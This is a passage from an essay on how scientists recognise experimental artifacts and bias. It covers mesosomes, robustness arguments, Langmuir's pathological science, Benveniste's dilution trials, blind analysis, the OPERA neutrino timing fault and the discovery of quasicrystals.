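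Other experiments tested the fixatives. In 1971 M. T. Silva reported that varying the osmium fixation changed the membranes of several kinds of bacteria, and in 1976 he and his colleagues published a larger series of microscopic and biochemical experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, various experiments showed that the fixatives directly damage membranes.

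Research on more complex cells suggests how such damage could produce folds. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* describes stacks of membrane that repeatedly looked convoluted after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. Fixation may draw out water and shrink the space inside the membrane, which then has to fold because its length stays the same. The same may happen in bacteria, although these experiments did not test it.

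By 1983 microscopists could look at frozen bacteria directly, without making a metal replica. Jacques Dubochet and his colleagues froze cells so that the water became a glass instead of forming crystals that could damage them. They then cut the frozen cells into thin sections and photographed them without fixing, staining or drying them. The knife caused severe damage, but they could recognise this damage because it always followed the direction of the cut. The images were sharp enough to show the 5.5-nanometre-wide membrane of *Staphylococcus aureus*. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), they concluded that mesosomes were artifacts and that large numbers of them appeared during osmium fixation. Two members of the team, Karl Lickfeld and Beate Menge, had co-written a 1974 paper on preserving *Staphylococcus* mesosomes in a "close-to-life" state.

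Some uncertainty remains about similar structures in damaged cells. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* describes mesosomes as fixation artifacts, but reports many mesosome-like membranes in *B. subtilis* grown for 12 hours with diaphorin, which harms it, and no conspicuous ones in untreated cells. *Riboflavin-Vancomycin Conjugate Enables Simultaneous Antibiotic Photo-Release and Photodynamic Killing* reports similar structures in *S. aureus* after treatment with a light-activated antibiotic, and none in untreated cells. Fixation alone cannot explain a difference between treated and untreated cells that were prepared the same way. The drugs may fold the membrane, or they may weaken it so that the fixative does more damage. Freezing treated cells without fixing them could help show which is happening.

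### How much is agreement worth?

A simple calculation shows why a shared preparation step matters so much. Suppose each of two techniques shows a structure with probability 0.9 if the structure is real and 0.1 if it is not, and that the chances were even beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the structure is real once one technique has shown it:

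0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

If the techniques make their errors independently, both will show a real structure with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both will show an unreal one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When they agree, the probability that the structure is real rises to:

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose that both techniques use the same fixative, and that it accounts for 0.08 of each technique's 0.1 chance of a false structure. Whenever the fixative creates the structure, both techniques show it. They could also both go wrong for separate reasons, but that adds less than 0.001. The chance that both show an unreal structure is therefore about 0.08, and agreement gives:

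0.81 / (0.81 + 0.08) ≈ 0.91

The second technique has raised the probability by only about one percentage point. Adding more techniques that use the fixative would hardly help. The chance that they all show a real structure is at most 0.9, and the chance that they all show an unreal one is at least 0.08, so their agreement can never raise the probability above about 0.92.

The shared error matters even more if a third technique, equally accurate but without the fixative, does not show the structure.

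| Result | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if the first two share a fixative |
|---|---|---|
| One technique shows the structure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two techniques show it | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Two show it, but a third without the fixative does not | 0.90 | 0.53 |

After the third result, someone who wrongly thought the first two techniques were independent would still be 90 per cent sure that the structure existed, while someone who knew about the fixative would be almost undecided.

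These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for mesosomes. The result also depends on how often the third technique misses real structures. If it missed half of them, the probability in the last column would fall only from 0.91 to about 0.85. The comparison with the nucleoid was important because it gave evidence about how often freezing without fixation hides real structures.

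### Did robustness fail?

The best-known example of robustness is Jean Perrin's argument, in the early twentieth century, that atoms exist. By his count, thirteen independent methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. It would be a remarkable coincidence for so many methods to agree if there were no molecules to count.

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome tested this kind of reasoning, and that the reasoning failed. As Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his case, electron microscopists spent 15 years treating images from a variety of preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes, then concluded that the techniques had created the structures. Rasmussen also thought the episode resembled the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves as described by the sociologist Harry Collins,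 who used it to illustrate the experimenters' regress. This is a circle in which scientists trust an instrument because it gives the right results, but need a trustworthy instrument to know which results are right.

Rasmussen was right that agreement between techniques misled the microscopists. But much of that agreement came from cells treated with osmium, so it was far weaker evidence than the number of techniques suggested. The results in Nanninga's 1968 paper are harder to explain by osmium treatment, because he froze some of the cells without fixing them.

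The charge of circularity is less convincing, because microscopists had reasons to trust freezing that did not depend on whether mesosomes existed. For example, frozen yeast grew again after thawing, although this did not prove that freezing preserved every membrane in a bacterium.

The philosopher Sylvia Culp replied that Rasmussen had not read enough of the research. She thought the more robust body of evidence ultimately went against mesosomes, and that microscopists were justified in using robustness to reject them. In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, she later extended the argument into an answer to Collins. She argued that reading an image always depends on a theory of how the technique works, but that scientists can escape this dependence by using several techniques, "each of which is theory-dependent in a different way" (quoted in Gandenberger, *Producing a Robust Body of Data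 with a Single Technique*).

The evidence from frozen cells partly supports her. A platinum replica of a cracked surface and a direct image of a frozen slice depend on different physics and need different interpretations, and neither revealed mesosomes in unfixed cells. However, both techniques involve freezing, so someone who believed in mesosomes could suspect that freezing destroyed them unless osmium had hardened them first. The evidence that fixatives damage membranes was important because it did not depend only on the absence of mesosomes in frozen cells.

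Several techniques can also miss the same real structure. According to the review *Bacterial TEM* (2010), methods that dry and stain bacteria failed to preserve the cytoskeleton, a set of protein filaments inside the cell. Researchers can now study these filaments using electron microscopy of frozen cells.

Another objection to Culp is that different techniques often give conflicting evidence. Some techniques showed mesosomes and others did not, so robustness could resolve the dispute only if scientists knew which side's evidence was more robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has found a way to measure robustness. The calculation above suggests that it depends more on how much the techniques' errors overlap than on how many techniques there are, but estimating that overlap requires knowing how each technique can go wrong.

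The philosopher Robert Hudson holds a similar view. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he rejects Culp's account and argues that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", trusting an image to the extent that they had reason to think the process behind it was reliable. At first they judged the electron microscope evidence reliable, but they stopped believing in mesosomes when experiments showed that preparing the samples produced them.

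This matches what the microscopists wrote. In 1971 Nanninga warned about chemically fixed material, and Dubochet and colleagues defended their images by explaining which kinds of damage their method avoided and how they recognised the rest. Hudson is less convincing when he argues that microbiologists would never have believed in mesosomes if they had relied on robustness, because freeze-etching did for a time appear to agree with the thin slices.

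Hudson's account is also compatible with some of what Culp wanted. Nanninga found the fault in fixation by comparing it with another technique, so such comparisons can help show which processes are reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcel Weber describes the evidence more simply. He thinks microbiologists did an ordinary causal experiment and found that the fixatives caused the mesosomes. This is the best description of Nanninga's comparison, in which adding osmium brought the pouches back.

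The argument later turned to whether philosophers should use such cases at all. In 2001 Rasmussen attacked philosophers who base rules of scientific method on history, again using the mesosome as his example. Hudson replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003). Nanninga had noticed that philosophers disagree about how science works, and he was glad of Hudson's passing remark that it would be hard to argue that he was not a scientist.

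Hudson went further in his book *Seeing Things*, arguing that robustness has little value and that the idea of independence behind it "lacks clarity". One of his targets is the philosopher Elliott Sober, who showed that two independent and at least slightly reliable witnesses are better evidence than one. Sober calls witnesses independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report does not change the probability of the other's. Hudson objects that a witness would then also be independent of himself. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga points out the mistake in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If a technique has a 0.9 probability of showing a real structure, that probability rises to 1 once we know that it has shown it. The report therefore changes its own probability and is not independent of itself.

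Hudson also advises scientists to use the most reliable method they have and ignore the rest. Stegenga thinks this throws away useful evidence, and he considers robustness helpful but fallible. The history of the mesosome supports Stegenga's objection. In the mid-1960s, microbiologists would probably have considered thin slices of osmium-fixed cells the most reliable way to study the inside of a bacterium. A microbiologist who followed Hudson's advice would have had no reason to look at Nanninga's frozen cells.

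## Could the errors have been recognized at the time?

Irving Langmuir thought that research on effects that do not exist had recognisable signs, and he had exposed one such effect himself. In 1929 the physicist Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, at Columbia University, sent alpha particles (helium nuclei) through a tube alongside a stream of electrons. They reported that about 80 per cent of the alpha particles captured an electron at certain exact voltages, and that a change of a hundredth of a volt made the effect vanish. Barnes measured it by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room.

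Langmuir's *Pathological Science* (1968), the transcript of a talk he gave in 1953, describes his visit to their laboratory. He secretly gave Hull, the assistant who set the voltage, a card listing when to switch it on and off. Barnes's counts still matched the voltage. Langmuir then realised that Hull sat back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, and that Barnes could see him. He told Hull to switch between 325 volts, where the effect was supposed to occur, and 320, where it was not, and to look equally busy at both. About half of Barnes's next twelve readings were right, as one would expect from guessing. Barnes blamed gas in the tube, but in 1931 he and Davis reported that they could not reproduce the effect.

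### Langmuir's signs and Rousseau's

Langmuir listed six signs drawn from this case, N-rays and some similar ones. In 1992 Rousseau, the chemist who had tested polywater made from heavy water, condensed the six into two, an effect at the limit of detection and a readiness to disregard accepted theory. He added a third that he considered more important than either: the investigator finds it almost impossible to do the experiment that could prove the claim wrong. His cases were polywater, cold fusion and some experiments on extreme dilution.

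| Sign | N-rays | Canals of Mars | Polywater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger cause has no stronger effect | Disputed | Hard to apply | Hard to apply |
| The effect is barely detectable | Yes | Yes | No, but the samples were tiny |
| Claims of great accuracy | Yes | Yes, on the maps | No |
| Fantastic theories | Later on | Yes | Partly |
| Excuses made up on the spot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support rises to about half, then fades | Roughly | Over decades | Within a few years |
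| Avoiding the decisive test (Rousseau) | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

N-rays fit Langmuir's list best, unsurprisingly, since he had them in mind when he wrote it. Even so, he may have overstated the fit. He said that ten bricks charged with N-rays had no more effect than one, but Blondlot had claimed that a 200-watt lamp made the effects easier to see. In Stradling's count of papers, support was 71 per cent over the whole affair, well above half. In any case, nobody can use the rise and fall of support to recognise an error until support has fallen.

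Polywater fits Langmuir's list of the signs of pathological science least well. The liquid plainly differed from water, and theorists explained it with ordinary quantum chemistry. Langmuir's talk first circulated in print in 1968, a year before Lippincott published his spectrum. A chemist who had read it would have found little on the list to count against polywater, except that its proponents met criticism with ad hoc excuses.

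### Do the signs pick out bad research?

Bauer objects that a good deal of admired research shows the same signs. The discovery that infectious proteins called prions cause disease, which earned Stanley Prusiner a Nobel Prize, fits Langmuir's list well. Particle physicists use computers to pick weak signals from heavy background noise, and the makers of atomic clocks claim accuracy to ten decimal places or more. Scientists routinely adjust the less important parts of a theory to protect its core. Nobody has measured how support for a sound new idea usually rises and falls, so there is no baseline for judging the last of Langmuir's signs.

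Christopher Cooper made a milder version of this argument in a letter to *Physics Today*, one of several in AIP's *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'* (1990). He thought only the lack of a link between the strength of cause and effect was really useful for diagnosis, and that even this would cast suspicion on the discovery of superconductivity. Langmuir had ridiculed Davis for saying that an alpha particle could capture an electron where only the electron's waves were present. Cooper pointed out that this looked like a description of quantum tunnelling, which is real. He still thought several signs together were a good reason to examine an experiment closely, but not to reject it.

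This seems right to me as a use for the list, but it leaves most of the work to whoever does the examining.

Bauer defends the researchers' methods and also argues that discoverers often have to be stubborn. When François Jacob and Sydney Brenner were looking for messenger RNA, they were so sure of their hypothesis that they restarted their experiment "over and over again". This argument is a good defence against a charge of misconduct. But Jacob and Brenner kept running an experiment that could have contradicted their hypothesis, which is different from refusing to run one.

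Rousseau's added sign therefore survives Bauer's criticism better than the others, but it describes how someone treats a particular test, not a whole career. Blondlot refused to identify the sealed boxes, yet he took great care over the timing of his photographs. Lowell stopped Douglass's experiments with artificial planets for a while, but he sent his own photographs to Schiaparelli to judge. Deryagin handed over 25 samples of polywater, then disowned them when the analysis went badly. Lippincott hardly fits the sign, since he published a list of problems with his own interpretation.

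Colleagues can also apply this sign before they know the answer by proposing a test, asking the claimant to agree that it is fair, and seeing what happens. Any supporter of polywater, for example, could have run the heavy-water test in 1969.

Passing a blind test does not always show that a method works. According to Langmuir, Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed to identify dissolved substances by watching for tiny changes in the brightness of a light. He also claimed to have discovered several new elements this way. Colleagues gave him twenty or thirty solutions with coded labels, and he identified them all. Yet the chemist Wendell Latimer, who used the method to report a heavy form of hydrogen, could never repeat his own result. Langmuir told the story second-hand and could not explain Allison's success.

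### The blinded trials in Benveniste's laboratory

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the Paris immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues. It reported that an antiserum still affected blood cells after as many as 120 tenfold dilutions, by which point almost certainly none of its molecules remained.

The experiment used basophils, white blood cells that contain granules of histamine and other substances. Antiserum against IgE, an antibody attached to the cells, makes them release the granules. A dye turns full basophils red but does not colour empty ones, so the experimenters counted red cells under a microscope. Fewer red cells than in a control meant a stronger reaction. Counting was difficult because only about one white blood cell in a hundred is a basophil.

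*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, had insisted before publication that other laboratories repeat the work. He then visited Benveniste's laboratory with Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific fraud, and the magician James Randi. For the double-blind experiments, the visitors sealed the code identifying the samples in an envelope, and the people counting the cells did not know which samples had received the diluted antiserum. According to Science Frontiers, four of the seven experiments during the visit succeeded, and the three that failed were the only double-blind ones.

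Rousseau describes two signs of bias in the earlier work. If a control seemed to react more than the diluted sample, the experimenters assumed they had made a mistake and counted again, but they had no such reason to recount a result they liked. Their repeated counts of the same sample were also closer together than chance would allow, except in the double-blind experiments. If samples contain 80 basophils on average, chance alone should make two counts differ by about ten. The closer agreement suggests that knowing the first count influenced the second.

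Benveniste's group also had evidence against the effect from a method that did not involve counting cells. Basophils release histamine when they release their granules, but the group found no histamine at high dilutions. Rousseau says they ignored this line of research.

Critics had reasonable complaints about the visit. None of the visitors had experience in immunology, as Science Frontiers (1988) reports, and Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* describes Randi doing magic tricks during a crucial test. There were also only three blinded experiments, which is few for a laboratory whose experiments sometimes failed for months at a time. But the unblinded experiments succeeded during the same visit, so the blinding is the most likely reason for the difference. The Center for Inquiry (1989) reports that many other researchers wrote in with negative results. A reply from Benveniste's side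 in The Anomalist claims that ten researchers later confirmed the effect, often in blind experiments, but this comes from an interested party.

Benveniste had allowed the decisive test but did not accept that it settled the matter. "It may be that all of us are wrong in good faith," he wrote in reply.

### Expectation in careful physics

Expectation can also distort measurements of things that do exist. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching tiny charged oil drops move through air. In 1913 he published a value of 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, about 0.6 per cent below the modern value of 1.602. Richard Feynman later said that the values other physicists published after Millikan rose gradually. In his account, they looked hard for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's and less hard when it was close.

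SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) compares this famous story with the published values, which do not show a slow drift. X-ray experiments gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929, and 1.603 in 1931. Two oil-drop experiments in 1936 gave 1.607 and 1.585. Most of the change came within about three years, as physicists adopted the X-ray method. The 1928 result is suspiciously close to Millikan's, but one result is weak evidence that his value influenced others.

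Millikan's own error came from the value he used for the viscosity of air. NIST, the American standards institute, says he relied almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake.

Feynman's explanation is still a good account of how bias can work, and *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same habit among particle physicists. Suppose the true value is 10, everyone expects 8, and an experiment has two faults, one that raises the result by 1 and one that lowers it by 1. The experimenter gets 10, finds the fault that raises it, and corrects the result to 9. Because 9 is closer to the expected 8, the experimenter stops looking for faults, even though this valid correction has moved the result away from the true value.

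Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* collects cases in which physicists' expectations seem to have influenced their results. The American physicist Barnett measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio twice and got 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard that Einstein and de Haas had found 1, he repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. The correct value is about 2. Nichols and Hull, who first measured the pressure of light, reported agreement with theory to within 1 per cent, but they had made several arithmetic mistakes. After correction, the difference was 10 per cent.

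The problem also occurs with electronic detectors. In 1967 a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported a dip in the middle of the peak on a graph of a particle called the A2. The odds against a chance dip seemed to be more than a thousand to one. Cromer, in *Pathological Science*, relates that the group divided its data into batches and looked for faults in any batch without the dip. One member reportedly said "we always found something", and the group discarded those batches. Cromer's quotation is second-hand, and he worked in the same department as the team that disproved the dip, but other groups confirmed that there was no dip.

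Bias is harder to find in the history of a measured value. Published values for the speed of light clustered around one number for years and then jumped to another, which Jeng takes as clear evidence of bias. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses similar jumps in four other quantities and points out that they came with large improvements in accuracy. Physicists had probably changed their technique, and the earlier results may have agreed because they shared an error.

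A better example is a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should equal 1 if every calibration is correct. Jeng reports that, given their stated uncertainties, the measurements had only a 1 in 200 chance of falling as close to 1 as they did. A shared error could move all the results away from 1 but would not explain why they varied so little.

### Hiding the answer

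Many physicists now guard against the influence of their expectations through blind analysis, in which they complete the analysis without seeing the answer. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he did not measure accurately until he had finished everything else and was ready to publish.

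Today a computer can do the same job by adding a secret number, called a hidden offset, to the result:

displayed result = actual result + hidden offset

Suppose an analyst measuring the electron's charge has an actual result of 1.602, but a hidden offset of −0.017 makes the screen show 1.585. If a correction lowers this to 1.583, the analyst knows that the result has fallen by 0.002 but not whether it has moved towards Millikan's value. The analyst can still compare two parts of the data, because both contain the same offset, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) notes that a second offset can also hide the effect of each correction.

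The group removes the offset when the analysis is finished. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) stresses that the researchers must agree beforehand to accept whatever result appears, without changing any step. Researchers do not use an offset to test whether an effect exists at all. They can instead settle the method on simulated data, or on early data left out of the final result.

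The physicist William Fairbank and his colleagues showed how much difference blind analysis can make. They had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge on small metal spheres, close to the thirds expected from free quarks. Critics suspected that this expectation had affected the complicated calculations. The group added a random offset to the data to hide the true values, then calculated the charges again. Jeng reports that once they removed the offset, the charges were +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted neither quarks nor any other major theory.

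*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* warns that blind analysis can make systematic errors harder to find, and that researchers may miss unexpected events in the data they have hidden from themselves. A strange value is often the first sign of faulty equipment, and a blinding offset can hide it.

Blinding also cannot remove errors that do not come from knowing the expected answer. A blinded chemist would have recorded the same spectrum from a contaminated tube of polywater. The Greenwich schoolboys drew the canals of Mars although they knew nothing about them. If a physicist in 1920 had repeated Millikan's experiment with a hidden offset but the same wrong value for the viscosity of air, they would probably have found Millikan's value again after removing the offset.

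## Was it theory, intervention or replication that exposed the errors?

Theory, intervention and replication each exposed some of these errors, but each also helped an error persist. Two later cases make the comparison fairer, because both readings contradicted accepted theory and only one was wrong. In 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but a faulty cable connection had caused the result. In 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, recorded a pattern that crystallographers thought no crystal could produce, and the pattern was genuine.

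### Neutrinos that arrived early

Neutrinos are very light, uncharged particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, near Geneva, sent a beam of them through the Earth's crust to OPERA, a detector about 730 kilometres away in Italy's underground Gran Sasso laboratory. Physicists had built OPERA to study how one type of neutrino turns into another, but could also use it to measure the particles' speed. Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to take 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) less, which would have put them about 18 metres ahead of the light.

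At first, the team could not time individual neutrinos, because CERN made them by firing protons at a target in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, and any proton in a pulse might have produced the neutrino that OPERA caught. The team therefore compared the shape of the proton pulses with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos and calculated the time shift that made them fit. The clocks at CERN and OPERA also had to agree. GPS signals do not reach underground, so an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre carried the time from the surface to OPERA's master clock, and the team corrected for the delay of about 41,000 nanoseconds.

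According to Cartwright (2024), in *Superluminal neutrinos*, the physicists were careful to use a blind analysis, in which one group fitted the data to an uncalibrated time and another applied the calibration afterwards. They measured the neutrinos as arriving 60.7 nanoseconds early. The uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds from chance and 7.4 from possible errors in the apparatus, so the result was six standard deviations from zero. But the 7.4 nanoseconds covered only the errors that the team knew about.

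Theory gave physicists strong reasons to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, detectors registered neutrinos from an exploding star 156,000 light years away, only three hours before anyone saw its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived almost four years early. Those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so it was still possible that only high-energy neutrinos outran light. But OPERA's data showed no difference in speed between its higher-energy and lower-energy neutrinos.

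A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, calculated that neutrinos moving this fast would throw off pairs of electrons and positrons on the way, losing about three-quarters of their energy each time. On average, a neutrino that left CERN with energy E₀ would reach Gran Sasso with an energy E given by:

1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/12.5⁵

Particle physicists usually measure energy in GeV. A neutrino that started with 17.5 GeV, the average for the beam, would arrive with about 12.1 GeV, and one that started with 50 GeV would arrive with just under 12.5 GeV. OPERA detected no such loss. Cohen and Glashow wrote that they had refuted the faster-than-light interpretation.

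Amelino-Camelia (2012) says in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science* that this was a little too strong, because the calculation assumed that relativity would fail in one particular way. He recalls that physicists put the odds against OPERA at about ten thousand to one. They based a factor of a thousand on experience, since nearly all shocking results turn out to be mistakes, and a further factor of ten on theory. He calls the contribution from experience small, but on his own figures it is much larger than the contribution from theory.

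Physicists could infer from theory that something was probably wrong, but not where the error was. Many suspected the statistical fitting of the long pulses. In October and November 2011 CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos gave the same result as before, and CERN (2011) announced that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement". The test had ruled out the statistical fitting as the cause, but it could not rule out a fault in the fibre or clock because it used the same ones.

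Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) report in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* that when the team remeasured the fibre delay in December, it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable was letting too little light through, and the master clock's slow electronics took longer to respond to the weaker signal. The clock ran late, so it recorded every neutrino's arrival too early. The delay returned to its old value when the team fixed the connection, and they could reproduce the error by screwing the connector in wrongly.

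A second fault had the opposite effect: the master clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made some arrivals look late. Correcting the fibre alone would have had the neutrinos arriving about 12 nanoseconds later than light. With both corrections they were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty.

Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, showed when the fibre fault began. Some arrive almost horizontally through a valley where the rock is thinner, and cross both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared the two detectors' times for 306 such muons. The difference jumped in August 2008 and back in December 2011, so the fault had affected all the neutrino data, including the short-pulse test. This comparison did not depend on neutrinos or on the distance to CERN.

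Other experiments also disagreed with OPERA. ICARUS, a detector in the same laboratory with its own timing system, had detected seven neutrinos from the short pulses. In March 2012, three weeks after OPERA announced its suspected faults, the ICARUS physicists reported that these neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. When CERN sent more short pulses in May, four detectors at Gran Sasso all gave times consistent with the speed of light.

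Cartwright thinks it is unfair to blame the team for missing the fault, because a bad connection normally weakens a signal without delaying it. Nobody outside the team guessed the cause either. But the fibre delay was the largest correction in the timing, and the team had last measured it in 2007, the year before the fault appeared. Repeating that measurement could have revealed the extra 73 nanoseconds even if nobody suspected the connector.

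### A crystal that theory ruled out

On 8 April 1982, at the US National Bureau of Standards, Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese that he had cooled very quickly. Atoms in an orderly arrangement scatter such a beam into sharp spots whose symmetry reflects that of the arrangement. He saw rings of ten spots and wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook.

By the definition of the time, the atoms in a crystal form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Such a pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth or a tenth. Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) outlines the proof for a fifth of a turn. Suppose a repeating pattern did have points around which a fifth of a turn left it unchanged, and take two that are as close together as any, at a distance d. Rotate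 each point around the other by 72 degrees, towards the same side. This produces two more such points, separated by:

d × (1 − 2 cos 72°) ≈ 0.38d

They are closer together than the closest pair, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to repeating patterns. Crystallographers also assumed that only repeating arrangements of atoms could produce sharp spots. They had good evidence, because X-ray studies of hundreds of thousands of crystals since 1912 had found no exception (Shechtman, 2013, *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*).

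The obvious alternative was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at different angles and their spots combine into a misleading pattern. Shechtman thought of this at once. He told the American Physical Society that he spent the afternoon looking for twins by every available method and found none. He also tilted the sample and found more fivefold axes, as well as threefold and twofold ones. The angles between these axes matched those of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces.

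Few colleagues believed him. One brought him a textbook to show that the pattern was impossible, and the leader of his group called him a disgrace and asked him to leave. "The scandal of polywater was still in the air," he recalls in APS's *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*, and he feared for his career. In 1984 the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected his paper with Ilan Blech without review, saying it would not interest physicists. According to NIST, as the Bureau is now called, John Cahn and Denis Gratias then helped them write a shorter version, which *Physical Review Letters* published that November.

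The paper gave full instructions for making the alloy, and researchers around the world soon telephoned Shechtman to say they had made it too. Cahn told the radio station KIOS (2011) that about 300 papers followed in the next year. But replication did not settle the matter, because twinned crystals would also have been reproducible. In October 1985 Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, argued in *Nature* that twinning explained the patterns.

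Many crystallographers wanted X-ray evidence, which they considered more precise. This required crystals a fraction of a millimetre across, but Shechtman's were about a thousandth of a millimetre. In 1987 researchers in Japan and France sent him X-ray patterns from larger samples, and the patterns had the same symmetry. When he showed them at a meeting of the International Union of Crystallography, he was told, "OK, Danny, now you are talking." Pauling remained unconvinced until his death in 1994.

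Theory also helped Shechtman. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had found a way to cover a plane with two kinds of tile in an orderly pattern that never repeats, and Alan Mackay had shown that such a pattern could produce sharp spots. Five weeks after Shechtman's paper, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt used this work to explain his result and named the materials quasicrystals. In 1992 the Union redefined a crystal as any solid that gives an essentially sharp diffraction pattern, whether or not its arrangement of atoms repeats.

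### Six cases side by side

| Case | What raised doubt | What settled the matter | What misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Failures abroad, and bright spots with the lamp off | Tests in which believers could not tell whether the rays were present | Confirmations in France and consistent measurements |
| Canals of Mars | Good observers who saw no lines | Large telescopes in steady air, then pictures from orbit | Shared maps and a theory that explained straight lines |
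| Polywater | Impurities, and the survival of ordinary water | Heavy water, chemical analysis and cleaner tubes | Replication around the world and an unfamiliar spectrum |
| Mesosomes | Frozen cells without them | Adding the fixative, which brought them back | Several techniques that used the same fixative |
| Fast neutrinos | Relativity and the 1987 supernova | The fibre repair, the muons and other detectors | A six-standard-deviation result and the short-pulse test |
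| Quasicrystals (real) | The rule against fivefold symmetry | X-ray patterns from larger crystals | The assumption that order requires repetition |

Someone who trusted theory alone would have been right about the neutrinos and wrong about the quasicrystals. People could have noticed at the time that physicists had tested relativity in many different ways, while the evidence against fivefold crystals came overwhelmingly from X-ray studies. These studies could not have detected crystals as small as Shechtman's, so seventy years of agreement were weaker evidence than they seemed.

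Theory about the phenomenon, such as relativity, can show that a reading is improbable, but finding the fault usually takes knowledge of the device or the observer. The OPERA team had to understand how their clock responded to a weak signal. With N-rays and the canals of Mars, the fault lay largely in the observers, so even a complete knowledge of lenses might not have stopped an astronomer from drawing canals. Research on how people see faint lights and small marks explained these errors.

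Replication exposed N-rays because physicists in Berlin and Cambridge could copy the apparatus without sharing the expectations of the observers in Nancy. But it lent support to polywater, because laboratories that followed the recipe also reproduced the contamination. Other laboratories reproduced Shechtman's quasicrystal alloy too, so the number of successful replications could not distinguish the real discovery from the false one. Researchers could tell them apart only by running tests that an artifact should fail. Polywater made from heavy water had the wrong spectrum for a form of water, while X-rays showed the same symmetry in larger quasicrystals.

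### How much theory does an intervention need?

Hacking argued that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one, because they can test what they see by intervening. If they change the specimen and the image changes as they predicted, they gain confidence in both the image and the instrument.

Wood exposed the error in Blondlot's N-ray readings through an intervention, removing the prism. The readings stayed the same without it, which made the error easy to see. Wood needed to know only that the prism should affect the readings, and he knew that from Blondlot's own account. He did not need a theory of N-rays or an explanation of why the observers saw bright positions.

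The heavy-water test was also an intervention with no visible effect, but its meaning was not obvious. Someone who knew nothing about molecular vibrations might have taken the identical spectra as evidence for polywater, since heavy water had apparently formed the same substance. Rousseau could conclude the opposite only because theory predicts that heavier hydrogen vibrates more slowly, which shifts the bands. He needed a theory connecting atoms to the spectrum, though not a theory of polywater's structure.

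Hacking's account therefore works best when the person making the claim has already predicted what the change should do. Otherwise, the prediction has to come from theory. Sometimes nobody can intervene, as with the surface of Mars in 1900 or a star that exploded 156,000 light years away.

### Franklin's strategies

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin accepts Hacking's argument but considers it incomplete. In an article he co-wrote for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds other strategies for deciding whether to believe an experiment. Experimenters can check that the apparatus reproduces known results, or that it shows artifacts they know are present, such as the spectrum of an oil mixed with the sample. They can rely on a well-supported theory of the apparatus or the phenomenon. They can also rule out other explanations, look for evidence in the pattern of the results,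 and use statistics.

The cases show that theory, intervention and replication can each give false confidence. When the Voyager spacecraft seemed to detect electric discharges in Saturn's rings, scientists defended the result by ruling out faulty transmission, lightning, dust and effects of the planet's surroundings. Lippincott had defended polywater in the same way. This kind of argument is only as good as its list of alternative explanations, and both Lippincott's list and OPERA's omitted the real cause.

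Tests of statistical significance protect only against chance. Particle physicists once treated three standard deviations as the informal standard for a new particle. Chance would produce a larger deviation 0.27 per cent of the time in any one place on a graph. They raised the standard to four, or 0.0064 per cent, because they were drawing so many graphs that false alarms were likely. OPERA's six standard deviations made chance a very poor explanation, but they could not rule out a loose connector, which shifts every measurement in the same direction.

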